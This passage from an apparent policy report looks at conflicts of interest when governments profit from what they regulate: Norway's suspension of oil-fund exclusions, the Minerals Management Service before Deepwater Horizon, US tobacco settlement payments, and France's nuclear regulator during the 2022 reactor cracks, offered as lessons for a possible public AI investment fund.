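Caterpillar, an American company, makes bulldozers that the Israeli military used to demolish Palestinian homes and other property. The Council concluded that Israeli forces were using the machines to violate the laws of war on a large scale and that the company had done nothing to prevent this. It recommended excluding Caterpillar under the criterion on war and conflict. The bank's board agreed, and in August 2025 it announced that it had excluded Caterpillar and five Israeli banks. The fund's stake in Caterpillar had been worth roughly $2 billion, about a thousandth of the fund.

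The decision came during a heated debate in Norway. Newspapers had revealed that the fund owned shares in Israeli companies involved in the destruction of Gaza, and the fund later sold them, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The government's domestic critics mostly wanted the fund to sell more.

By contrast, the US State Department said in September that it was "very troubled" by the fund's exclusion of Caterpillar. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested imposing tariffs on countries that refused to do business with American companies, or denying visas to people who ran funds that did so.

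When Norway excluded the retailer Walmart in 2006 over its treatment of workers, the American ambassador complained publicly, but Norway kept the exclusion in place until 2019. Foreign criticism alone therefore does not explain what happened in 2025. By then the fund was more than ten times as large as in 2006, and the American government was much more willing to use tariffs against allies.

Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg was more worried about large American technology companies than about Caterpillar. Several of them sell computing services to Israel's government. Stoltenberg thought there was an imminent danger that the Caterpillar reasoning would lead the fund to sell its shares in one of them and so weaken its returns, according to *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an analysis for the public broadcaster NRK (Tollersrud, 2026). He said that selling shares in some of the world's largest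 companies would conflict with the fund's purpose of being a broad global index fund.

The Council might not have gone that far. It treated specially adapted products and important contributions as stronger grounds for exclusion, and a technology company could have argued that it sold the same general service to everyone. The Council had also described its threshold for exclusion as high. Stoltenberg acted before it had made any such recommendation.

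### The suspension

Stoltenberg told parliament on 23 October 2025 that the ethical framework needed a review, and on 4 November parliament voted to ask the government for one. The resolution, quoted in the Norwegian Government's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, repeated that the fund should seek the highest possible return at acceptable risk. It also stopped the Council from recommending exclusions, and the bank from deciding on them, until a new framework was in place. Three days later the ministry repealed the old guidelines and issued temporary ones.

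The new rules, set out in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), kept every ethical criterion, but the bank can no longer exclude a company for meeting one. The Council still investigates companies and applies the same threshold. When it finds an unacceptable risk, it sends the bank an assessment, which the bank may use in its talks with the company and in its votes. The bank can still sell shares as part of its ordinary management of the fund.

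During the suspension, the bank can still let excluded companies back in on the Council's advice, but it cannot exclude more.

The Council's assessments are also secret, except when it recommends readmitting a company or ending an observation. Outsiders cannot tell how many companies it would have wanted to exclude since November 2025, or whether a large technology company is among them. This makes it hard to judge whether talks work as well as exclusion did.

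In *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*, Gjerde and Andreassen (2026) reported that former Council member Cecilie Hellestveit thought Norway had lost power as a promoter of ethical investment. There is good reason to expect this, because a company has more to gain from answering an investor's questions when an unsatisfactory answer could put it on a public blacklist. The Council had also learned that companies with good written policies did not necessarily follow them, and auditors found something similar when they checked Norway's oil safety regulator. If the bank relies on talks, it needs some way to verify what companies tell it.

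The suspension shows how a government can get around a separation rule without breaking it. Stoltenberg asked parliament to change the procedure before an unwelcome case arrived. He did not order the bank to keep any company's shares or interfere in a case. The Council kept its members, staff, budget and formal independence, but nobody could act on its findings as before.

Parliament was entitled to do this, because the Council is unelected and applies values that politicians have agreed on and may change. But some critics thought the change was too hasty. ICAN Norge, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, complained in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that the pause had skipped the normal committee stage in parliament.

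The finance ministry also has a conflict of interest, because it prepares a budget that depends on the fund and writes the fund's ethical rules. In March 2026 a United Nations working group on business and human rights wrote to Norway's foreign minister about the management of the fund. Finance Minister Stoltenberg replied instead because he was responsible for the fund's framework, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights* (2026).

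### How much the largest companies mattered

The fund's ten largest shareholdings, most of them in technology companies, make up more than 20% of the value of its shares. Shares are about 70% of the fund, so those ten companies account for roughly 14% of its total value, or 3 trillion kroner. That is around 150 times what it had invested in Caterpillar. More than half of the fund's money is in the United States.

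If the fund had excluded these companies, it would have sold their shares at market price and bought others, losing only some trading costs. Whether it ended up better or worse off would have depended on how the excluded companies performed compared with the rest of the fund. For example, if the ten largest did five percentage points better than the rest in the following year, Norway would miss out on about 150 billion kroner, and it would be better off by the same amount if they did five points worse.

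Nobody knows which of these will happen. The government usually argues for a broad portfolio on the grounds that narrowing it adds risk without adding expected return. That is a sound argument against excluding the largest companies, but it is weaker than Stoltenberg's warning that exclusion would reduce returns. A portfolio with so much in a few technology companies is also less diversified than the phrase "broad index fund" implies. In February 2026 the ministry asked the bank to analyse this concentration risk, and the bank responded in September with Norges Bank Investment Management's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026).

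The Norwegian Ministry of Finance gave other reasons for the suspension in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). It cited the most serious security situation since the Second World War, longer and more complicated supply chains, and the blurred boundary between civilian and military technology. Stoltenberg said it was becoming harder to decide what counts as contributing to a serious violation.

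The Council's own account of its war cases confirms this difficulty, but the difficulty is the same for small companies as for large ones. A cloud company with 500 employees can sell to an army just as a much larger one can, and deciding whether to exclude it raises the same questions. Stoltenberg's warning was about company size, which affects only the cost to the fund.

Fear of American retaliation may have mattered as much as returns. In February 2026 the central bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said that some aspects of how the fund is managed might strengthen confidence in it at home but weaken its position and investment opportunities abroad. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* attributed the suspension to that tension. Norway also depends on the United States for its defence, so it would have had reason to avoid a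 quarrel even if the fund had been small.

The two motives are hard to separate, because large American investments give the US government something to threaten. But they matter differently for AI, because an American fund that owned American AI companies would not have to fear a foreign government punishing it for selling their shares. Pressure would come from the companies and from the residents it serves.

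Even with these other motives, Stoltenberg's statements are unusually direct evidence, because he said publicly, as finance minister, that a check on companies should stop partly because it might make the state sell its most valuable shares.

### Why an exclusion is different from a safety order

Unlike a safety regulator, the Council on Ethics cannot enter a company's premises, demand documents, delay a product or impose a fine. If the fund sells its shares in a company, another investor buys them and the company keeps selling the same products to the same customers. The company may suffer bad publicity and a slightly lower share price, but it does not have to change anything.

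The suspension therefore weakened an ethical check on Norway's own investments but did not reduce the powers of its regulators. Norway's authorities can still act against technology companies in which the fund holds shares, and at least one has done so. In August 2023 the country's data protection authority began to fine Meta, the owner of Facebook, one million kroner a day over its use of personal data for advertising, although the fund held a large stake in the company. The fine was far too small to affect the fund, so the case provides little evidence of how Norway would handle an order that cost a company a tenth of its value.

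The decisions would also cost the state different amounts. The fund owns about 1.5% of a typical listed company. If a regulator's order destroyed $6 billion of a company's value, as in the earlier invented example of a delayed AI model, Norway's share of the loss would be about $90 million, or less than 0.01% of the fund. A Norwegian finance minister would have little financial reason to resist such an order.

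To exclude the same company, the fund would have to sell its entire holding, which could be worth several hundred billion kroner. The cost of a safety order to the state depends on its share of the company, while the effect of an exclusion depends on the share of the fund invested in that company. Norway owns only a small part of even the largest technology companies, but Stoltenberg was troubled that together they make up a large part of its fund.

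If a government fund held half of every large American AI company, the government would lose a lot of money when a regulator stopped a product, and would find it difficult to sell any one company's shares in protest. Norway's experience is direct evidence only of the difficulty of selling. It makes it more plausible that ownership would restrain a regulator, because the same ministers would have the same concern about the budget, but it does not show how strong that effect would be. An agency that has its own legal powers and faces demands for action from accident victims might be harder to restrain than an advisory council.

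The suspension also makes exclusion look less reliable as a safeguard for an AI fund, because Norway stopped excluding companies when the next candidates might have been among its largest holdings. This weakens one argument for public stakes, that a fund would sell its shares in a reckless company.

### The Gjedrem committee's proposals

On the day it issued the interim guidelines, the government appointed a nine-member committee, chaired by former Norges Bank governor Svein Gjedrem, to propose permanent ones. The committee delivered its 430-page report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026.

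The committee wants the Council to keep assessing companies independently but stop recommending what the fund should do about them. Norges Bank would decide that itself, and would generally try active ownership first and exclude a company only if that failed. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes these proposals. It was published by NHH, the business school where committee member Alexander Cappelen is a professor.

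| | Before November 2025 | Interim rules | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's task | Recommend exclusion or observation | Inform the bank of risky companies | Assess the risk, without recommending a measure |
| Council's advice on new cases | Public | Secret | Secret |
| New exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed, normally after talks have failed |
| Who chooses the measure | Bank, on the Council's recommendation | Bank, without the option of exclusion | Bank |

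Putting engagement first changes practice more than it changes the written rules. The bank already had to consider active ownership before it excluded a company, but between 2015 and 2025 it used active ownership for only ten of the companies that the Council had wanted to exclude or observe. If talks become the normal first step, an exclusion could come years later than under the old rules, and the bank would have to decide when talks had failed.

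Under the committee's proposal, the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them would stay public, but Tollersrud reported that the Council's advice to the bank's board would not. The public would then learn why the bank had excluded a company, but not that it had decided to keep one despite the Council's serious concerns. Outsiders would want to examine a decision to keep a very large company.

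The proposals would also give financial considerations more weight. In 2021 parliament unanimously affirmed that the fund had two equally important ethical aims: to earn returns for present and future generations, and to stay out of companies that cause or contribute to serious violations. The committee kept both aims but put the fund's contribution to welfare first and spoke of balancing them. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reported that the committee would let economic considerations override ethical ones. The bank could then weigh an exclusion against the benefits of keeping the fund broadly invested and the risk of foreign retaliation.

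The committee argues for this by pointing to how much has changed since Norway wrote the first guidelines. The fund is far larger and pays for much more of the welfare state, so a mistake would affect more people. It also attracts more attention abroad. An expert council that advises the finance ministry had warned that foreigners might see the fund as a tool of Norwegian foreign policy. In January 2026, the council asked for more weight on the financial objective and more realistic expectations of responsible investment. The economist Karen Helene Ulltveit-Moe sat on both the council and the Gjedrem committee.

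There are also practical arguments for the change. The bank knows the companies, votes at their meetings and talks to their managers, so it may be better placed than the Council to judge which measure would work. A public recommendation to exclude a company can also undermine talks that the bank has already begun with it. If the fund sells its shares, it loses its votes, which are its only formal influence over a company. Active ownership may well do more good than exclusion when a company wants to improve.

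The weakness of these arguments is that they apply most strongly to the companies that most need an outside check. A bigger company makes up more of the fund, so excluding it reduces diversification more. It is also more likely to have a powerful government behind it. If both facts count against exclusion, the fund could exclude a small company and keep a bigger one that did the same thing. Critics have therefore argued that the biggest companies would become too big to exclude.

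The bank could answer that the fund should try harder to change a larger company before selling its shares, since improving that company's conduct would help more people. That is reasonable as long as the effort has a deadline and the bank can still sell at the end. But the fund holds only about 1.5% of the votes in a typical company, and some technology founders hold a majority of the votes in theirs. Talks with a founder-controlled company may achieve little, and any company has less reason to listen if it knows the fund will never sell.

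Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warned that the proposals could greatly weaken independent scrutiny of human rights and reduce transparency. It called them the most serious setback to the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that letting financial considerations override ethical ones would in practice weaken the fund's climate requirements, which the committee otherwise left mostly unchanged.

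According to Tollersrud, Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, thought that limiting the Council's role would invite political interests in Norway and abroad to put more pressure on the authorities. When an independent body gives public advice on fixed criteria, a minister can tell an angry foreign government that the decision was not political. If the bank may consider retaliation, threats can influence its decision, which gives other governments a reason to make them. Sandbu also thought Norway's reputation would suffer if the country, richer than ever, could no longer afford its ethics.

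The committee caused the most anger by proposing to let the fund invest in nuclear-weapons makers based in the United States, Britain and France, the allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The fund currently excludes the British company BAE Systems, although Norway is buying frigates from it. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund avoids the companies that make the deterrent credible. The state's role as a customer and ally conflicted with its ethical rules, as it could with AI companies that supply the armed forces.

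Parliament is divided over the proposals. The Progress Party, on the right, welcomed them, and the Conservatives called them a good starting point. The Liberals described investment in nuclear weapons as enormously problematic. Norway's News in English reported that the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the Labour government needs to pass its budget, were strongly opposed. Labour could probably pass the new rules with votes from the right, but would risk trouble with the parties that keep it in office.

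Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that the government would take a position after a public consultation. The matter will then go to parliament, with decisions due in 2027. LO (2026), Norway's largest trade union confederation, says Stoltenberg has told it that the framework from 2027 will build on the UN and OECD standards for responsible business. Until parliament and the government settle the new rules, the fund can readmit companies but cannot exclude any.

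## Offshore drilling and tobacco settlements: when governments depend on the revenue

Norway's concern about the largest technology companies came from the shares it held in them. A government can have a similar conflict of interest without owning shares if an industry pays it a regular income. Until 2010, a single American agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them, and enforced safety rules on their rigs. Since 1998, cigarette companies have paid American states a yearly sum that depends on how many cigarettes the companies sell.

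### One agency for leases, royalties and safety

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. More than four million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which published its report in January 2011.

The Department of the Interior had created MMS in 1982 to manage offshore minerals and the income from them. Oil companies paid the agency for leases and then paid royalties on what they produced. In the years before the accident, the agency usually collected more than $10 billion a year from federal waters and from federal and tribal land. That was about half a percent of federal revenue, whereas Alaska got 85% of its revenue from oil at the time of the Exxon Valdez spill.

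The Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected revenue from offshore leases and also reviewed drilling plans, issued permits and inspected rigs. Under a 1978 law, it had to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources while protecting people and the environment. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits often pushed MMS to put development first. Revenue collection was in a separate division from leasing and safety, but the same agency head oversaw all three.

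### Few inspectors and small fines

Soon after the accident, three senior Interior officials reviewed the agency's inspections in the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010). In the Gulf, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities. The agency had lost 36% of its staff since 1983, while offshore oil production had almost tripled. In its New Orleans district, requests to modify drilling permits rose 71% between 2005 and 2009. Some companies phoned one district office after another until they found an engineer who would approve a request.

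Almost half of the inspectors who answered a survey said they had not received enough training, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. In 2009 inspectors worked alone on 41% of visits. They rarely arrived unannounced, partly because Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some facilities.

Most of the inspectors interviewed said that companies pressed them to report fewer violations. Workers told them that a violation would cost someone a bonus or a job. One new inspector cited several violations on his first day, and the company complained about his behaviour before he got back to the office. Another arrived at a facility to find that the operator had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer.

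The law capped fines at $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day running a facility. The largest possible fine for a one-day violation was therefore 3.5% to 7% of a day's costs. Collecting a fine could take almost a year. In 2009 the agency recorded 2,298 violations, referred 87 for fines, and collected $919,000.

But the American agency also shut down whole facilities 121 times that year, about once for every 19 violations. Norway's separate safety regulator suspended operations only once in five years, after finding 1,268 breaches. The comparison is rough, because American inspectors worked from a list of more than 800 specific violations and some shutdowns may have been brief. Still, the agency's interest in revenue did not stop its inspectors from regularly using their strongest power, even though a shutdown delays the government's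 royalties as well as the company's income.

### Safety rules that the industry delayed

The agency was weaker when it tried to write new rules. Under several presidents it proposed requiring each company to manage its own work and that of its contractors under a documented safety system. The industry opposed this, and MMS's successor adopted the requirement only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. Contractors mattered at Macondo because BP had hired Transocean to supply and run the rig and Halliburton to cement the well.

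MMS also proposed requiring companies to report more about accidents, so that it could spot dangerous trends. Companies complained about the cost, the White House's Office of Management and Budget agreed with them, and MMS dropped the idea. As a result, companies had no legal duty to report uncontrolled releases of oil and gas or narrowly avoided accidents.

This left the government with poor information. The United States had a higher reported death rate in offshore drilling than Britain, Norway, Canada or Australia, but the lowest reported injury rate. The National Commission thought companies were probably failing to report many injuries.

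Separating safety regulation from revenue collection would not have saved the reporting rule, because the Office of Management and Budget was already outside the agency. A separate regulator might have fought harder for both rules, but it would have faced the same companies and the same White House office.

### How far the mixed duties were to blame

The commission's co-chairs, Graham and Reilly, told Congress that most of the mistakes at Macondo came from a failure of management by BP, Halliburton and Transocean (*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, 2011). Workers misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed. The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk, at least seven of which saved time. *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), written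 by staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce after seven hearings on the disaster, also described a series of mistakes by the companies.

The National Commission attributed the government's part in the disaster to confused goals, pressure from politicians and industry, and too little money and technical skill. It did not estimate how much each contributed. It argued that mixing the agency's duties had "led inevitably to internal tensions" and made the agency more vulnerable to outside pressure, and that the other weaknesses compounded the problem.

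Lack of skill explains some of the failures better than the mixed duties do. No federal rule described how to carry out the pressure test or what result counted as a pass. MMS also approved one of the nine risky decisions, a plan to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well. The official who approved it may have been eager for revenue, or may not have understood the danger. Congress, which set the agency's budget, was also partly responsible for the shortage of inspectors.

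The agency's handling of royalties also makes it hard to believe that it cared mainly about revenue. Companies blocked its attempts to change how they valued oil for royalties, and a drafting mistake in some leases was costing the public tens of billions of dollars, by the commission's account. An agency trying to collect as much as possible would have guarded against both. MMS seems to have given way to companies on royalties as well as on safety, which looks more like regulatory capture than a drive to raise revenue. An agency can have both problems, though, because a government in a hurry to sell leases may still be careless about the royalties that come years later.

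The agency's Pacific coast offices had the same mixed duties as its Gulf offices, but they had five inspectors for 23 production facilities, about one for every five, as well as better equipment and clearer procedures. Mixed duties therefore did not always lead to thin inspection. But the Gulf produced most of the oil, so its offices had both more revenue to protect and more work to do, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of revenue from the effect of workload.

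### The split into three bodies and the 2026 merger

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar began to break up MMS within a month of the explosion, starting with revenue collection.

| Period | Leasing | Safety | Revenue collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–2010 | Minerals Management Service | Minerals Management Service | Minerals Management Service |
| 2010–2011 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement | Same bureau as leasing | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
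| 2011–2026 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| From July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

The National Commission called Salazar's plan a significant improvement but thought it would not fully protect safety officials from pressure to raise production and revenue. It wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency within Interior. The agency's director would have an engineering or technical background and serve for five or six years, so that the job did not change hands with each president. The director could also match the federal nuclear regulator's pay for engineers.

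The commission also wanted the industry to pay for its own regulation through fees, which at the time covered only about 3% of the regulator's budget. Fees would make the regulator less dependent on Congress. But if they rose with production, the regulator would lose money when drilling stopped, as Alaska's spill programme does.

The separate safety bureau was slow to become effective. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) that the reorganisation was complete but that Interior still had trouble putting new requirements into practice. In *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), GAO found that the bureau was still investigating accidents under policies that predated the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In 2012, the bureau's leaders had begun work on a way to identify the most dangerous production facilities,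 but they were still testing it in 2016. GAO blamed this partly on their failure to consult their own staff.

In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its High-Risk List of federal programmes that need close attention. It removed it in 2021, after Interior had dealt with long-standing problems, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council (2021), an industry association. The new structure therefore took about ten years to satisfy the auditors. This fits the view that lack of skill was a large part of the original problem, because a reorganisation can quickly remove a conflicting duty, but inspectors still have to be trained.

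Interior announced in April 2026 that it would merge its separate offshore leasing and safety bureaus, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on July 10. The merged agency's new director has nine months to decide its structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement. Revenue collection stays in a separate office under a different assistant secretary.

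In the Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that having two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff. He pointed out that the safety rules written since 2010 remain in force and that Interior conducts more than 12,000 offshore inspections a year. He also wrote that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies rather than the way MMS was organised.

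That fairly describes what the reviews said about the immediate causes, but it leaves out the commission's criticism of the regulator. A safety regulator exists partly to catch companies' mistakes, so the companies' guilt does not show that the regulator was well organised. The savings may still be real. Even before the disaster, many reformers had wanted to combine more of the government's work on minerals, as Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes.

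The merger brings back only part of the old conflict of interest. The officials who collect royalties still do not supervise inspectors, but the inspectors once again share a chief with the officials who promote drilling. Burgum's stated aims included advancing the administration's policy of "energy dominance", which gives that chief a reason to favour production even without responsibility for the revenue. Former investigators warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Two days before the order, senior Democrats had asked GAO to investigate the plan (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

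Burgum could merge the bureaus by order because Salazar had separated them by order. Congress never passed the law the commission wanted. Political support for strict oversight had faded quickly. Carrigan notes that attention had returned to encouraging exploration before BP capped the well.

### How the tobacco settlement pays the states

In the 1990s American states sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest manufacturers, including Philip Morris. The states gave up their claims, and in return the companies accepted limits on advertising and agreed to make yearly payments for as long as they sell cigarettes. The payments were estimated at the time to total $206 billion over the first 25 years.

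Each state receives a fixed percentage of the total settlement payment. The total rises with inflation and falls, almost in proportion, when national cigarette sales fall. It can also fall if the companies that signed the settlement lose customers to manufacturers that did not. A state can avoid its share of this second reduction by strictly enforcing a law that requires those manufacturers to set money aside for future claims. The states therefore have a financial reason to police the small competitors of the companies they sued.

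A state's own campaign against smoking has little effect on the settlement payment it receives. Suppose the payments total $9 billion a year, and a state with 2% of the country's cigarette sales receives 2% of the money, or $180 million. If the state cuts its residents' smoking by 10%, national sales fall by only 0.2%, and the state loses about $360,000. If smoking falls by 10% everywhere, the state loses about $18 million. It also loses tax on every pack its residents no longer buy, but that reason to tolerate smoking existed before the settlement.

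So the settlement gives a state little reason to neglect its own anti-smoking programmes, but a much stronger reason to worry about threats to the whole industry or one of its largest companies.

### The Illinois appeal bond

Such a threat arose in March 2003, when an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ruled that Philip Morris had deceived smokers into thinking "light" cigarettes were less harmful and ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. The state of Illinois was to receive $3 billion of this as punitive damages. To appeal without first paying the judgment, the company had to post a bond guaranteeing payment if the appeal failed. Byron set the bond at $12 billion.

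Philip Morris said that it could not post a bond that large and might have to file for bankruptcy. It also warned that it might miss a settlement payment of about $2.5 billion due to the states in mid-April. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, then asked the court to accept a smaller bond. They argued that a bankruptcy could interrupt money already included in their states' budgets. Many states were short of money that spring, although settlement payments equaled only a little over 1% of state tax revenue.

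Byron reduced the bond in April to $800 million in cash, payable in instalments, plus a $6 billion note that Philip Morris already held from its parent company. Philip Morris made its April payment. An appeals court restored the original bond in July, but the Illinois Supreme Court reversed that decision in September and threw out the verdict in 2005 because federal regulators had allowed companies to describe cigarettes as "light".

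The attorneys general openly cited the states' income as a reason to help a company they had once sued. But they did not ask the court to overturn the verdict, and one can reasonably argue that a company should not have to go bankrupt to appeal. A bankruptcy might also have put health programmes at risk without removing any cigarettes from the market. The episode is strong evidence that states will protect a company whose payments they rely on, but weaker evidence that they will relax rules meant to prevent harm.

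Florida, one of the four states with an earlier settlement, had protected the industry in a similar way. In May 2000, while a Miami jury was considering punitive damages against the cigarette companies, the state legislature capped the appeal bond in such cases at $100 million. The jury awarded about $145 billion in July, and the companies were able to appeal. Most states later passed their own caps.

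### States that borrowed against their payments

Some states wanted their tobacco settlement money sooner, so they sold bonds that they promised to repay from future settlement payments. In a 2014 investigation for ProPublica, Podkul found that governments had received about $3 billion from one type of these bonds and promised to repay $64 billion.

A state that borrows against its future tobacco settlement payments could have less reason to care how many cigarettes companies sell. If investors can claim only those payments, they bear the loss when people stop smoking. But some states also promised to cover a shortfall from their own budgets, so they still stood to lose money if sales fell. Borrowing could also make it harder for a state to reduce smoking, because a state that has spent its future payments has no settlement money left for anti-smoking programmes.

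Wisconsin's experience supports the pessimistic view. The state sold its future tobacco settlement payments in 2002 and used most of the proceeds to balance its budget. But Massachusetts, which had not borrowed against its payments, cut its anti-smoking programme from roughly $50 million a year to less than $3 million between 2002 and 2004. A state short of money may both borrow and cut its health programmes, so even if borrowers cut more than other states, that would not show that borrowing caused the cuts.

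Other states that borrowed against their tobacco settlements adopted stricter tobacco policies. New York raised more than $4 billion from tobacco bonds in 2003 and banned smoking in almost all bars and restaurants that July. California also borrowed heavily that year. Its voters later raised the cigarette tax by $2 a pack and, in 2022, upheld a ban on most flavoured tobacco.

Smoking bans are better evidence than higher tobacco taxes of whether states will act against their own financial interest, because higher taxes usually bring a state more money, while a ban on smoking in bars reduces its income from both taxes and the settlement. No state had a complete ban covering workplaces, restaurants and bars in 2000, but 25 did by the end of 2010, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so settlement income did not stop those states from adopting bans.

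The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, has repeatedly found that states spend only about 3% of their income from tobacco taxes and settlements on preventing smoking and helping people quit. Legislators may want to protect the revenue, or they may just have had other uses for the money.

### Conflicts inside an agency and inside a budget

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had an agency-level conflict of interest because it was responsible for both revenue and safety. A government can remove this kind of conflict by giving the two jobs to different bodies, as Norway did with its petroleum regulator in 2004 and the United States did after Deepwater Horizon. This works only as long as the bodies stay separate, and it does not fix a lack of staff or expertise.

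The tobacco settlement created a conflict of interest for whole state governments. The attorneys general who intervened in Illinois did not manage the payments. They acted because their states relied on the money, so moving it to another office would not have changed what they did. No reorganisation can remove such a conflict, because the legislature that spends the income also writes the safety laws and sets the regulator's budget. A government can only reduce its dependence, for example by saving the money in a diversified fund or giving up part of it.

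MMS also faced some pressure to protect federal budget revenue, which is why the commission doubted that splitting the agency would be enough. The pressure was probably less severe than in the tobacco case, because losing one offshore company's payments would not have caused a serious shortfall in the federal budget. Any income tied to sales, including the share of revenue that the federal government has sought on some chip exports, can create both kinds of conflict.

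A separation rule for AI would not reduce the government's need for the money. A fund under the Sanders bill might pay out $350 billion a year, nearly 7% of current federal revenue and several times the share of state revenue that the tobacco settlement provided in 2003. The federal government would also lack the protection that the settlement gives a state that acts alone. When New York banned smoking in bars, every state shared the small loss in settlement payments, but if a federal regulator stopped an AI product, the federal fund would bear the public's entire loss.

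## State-owned nuclear operators: strict regulators in France and Japan

A federal AI fund would make the public bear most of the loss when a company has to stop for safety reasons. France and Japan have both been in this position with nuclear operators. The French state owned 84% of Électricité de France (EDF), which runs all 56 of the country's reactors, when cracked pipes closed many of them in 2022. The Japanese state has held just over half the votes in the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) since 2012, and the nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from running its largest plant for more than two and a half years of that time. These episodes are evidence that owning an operator does not always make a state a weak regulator.

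### EDF and the French safety authority

EDF was listed on the stock market for almost 18 years, with the state as its main shareholder. In July 2022, during the shutdowns, the government announced that it would buy out the other shareholders for €9.7 billion. The state has held all the shares and voting rights since 8 June 2023, according to EDF's *Implementation of the squeeze-out procedure in respect of the equity securities* (2023).

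A law of 13 June 2006 made the safety regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), independent of every ministry. Five commissioners run it, each serving a single six-year term. The president of France appoints three of them, and the heads of the two chambers of parliament appoint one each. ASN licenses reactors, inspects them and can order one to stop, but the government still decides whether a new plant may be built. ASN's chairman, Bernard Doroszczuk, told a parliamentary inquiry that the law gives ASN no role in energy policy (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 29*, 2023). Its job is to protect people and the environment and to inform the public.

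### How cracked pipes closed the reactors

EDF inspects each reactor thoroughly every ten years. During the inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor in October 2021, ultrasound detected possible defects in the welds of some pipes. The pipes belong to a system that would inject water into the reactor after a major leak, to stop the nuclear reaction and cool the core. EDF cut out samples, and its laboratory found stress corrosion, which is cracking that occurs when metal is under tension in a corrosive environment.

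Nobody had expected stress corrosion there. The ultrasound method was designed to find cracks caused by temperature changes and was less effective at finding those caused by stress corrosion. EDF had seen similar signals at other reactors and may have wrongly dismissed them as false alarms, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022). EDF therefore had to recheck reactors that had already passed inspection.

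| Date | What EDF did | How ASN responded |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | Reported the defects at Civaux 1, then shut Civaux 2 and both Chooz reactors for checks | Inspected the work and kept the final say on repairs and restarts |
| February 2022 | Submitted a safety analysis and named six more reactors to check first | Found the analysis incomplete and asked for more |
| July 2022 | Proposed to inspect every reactor by 2025, starting with the most vulnerable | Accepted the plan, but wanted Belleville 2 checked earlier than 2024 |
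| Autumn 2022 | Asked to restart Cattenom 1 and repair it in 2023 | Refused until EDF had repaired the welds |
| March 2023 | Tightened its checks after finding a crack 23 mm deep at Penly 1 | Asked for further talks, then accepted the new timetable in April |

According to the French Senate, 30 reactors were shut in mid-May 2022, but only 12 because of corrosion. Most of the others were closed for maintenance, some of which EDF had postponed during the pandemic. Over the whole year, EDF shut about 15 reactors or extended their closures to look for cracks.

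EDF decided on the shutdowns itself. Doroszczuk testified that it reacted immediately and took reactors out of service without hesitation. The shutdowns are therefore weaker evidence of a strict regulator than they would be if ASN had had to force the state company to stop. EDF did know that ASN could order a shutdown, and it could not restart a reactor with cut pipes until ASN had approved the repair. But a careful operator might have done much the same under a lenient regulator.

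Cattenom 1 is a better test. EDF wanted to run the reactor through the winter, when France was short of electricity, and repair it the following year. ASN was not convinced that two of the affected welds would hold and insisted on repairs first, according to ASN's *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2022). Contracts for winter electricity cost about €1,000 per megawatt-hour in early September. At that price, a 1,300-megawatt reactor produces about €31 million of electricity a day. Prices had fallen by November, but the refusal was still expensive.

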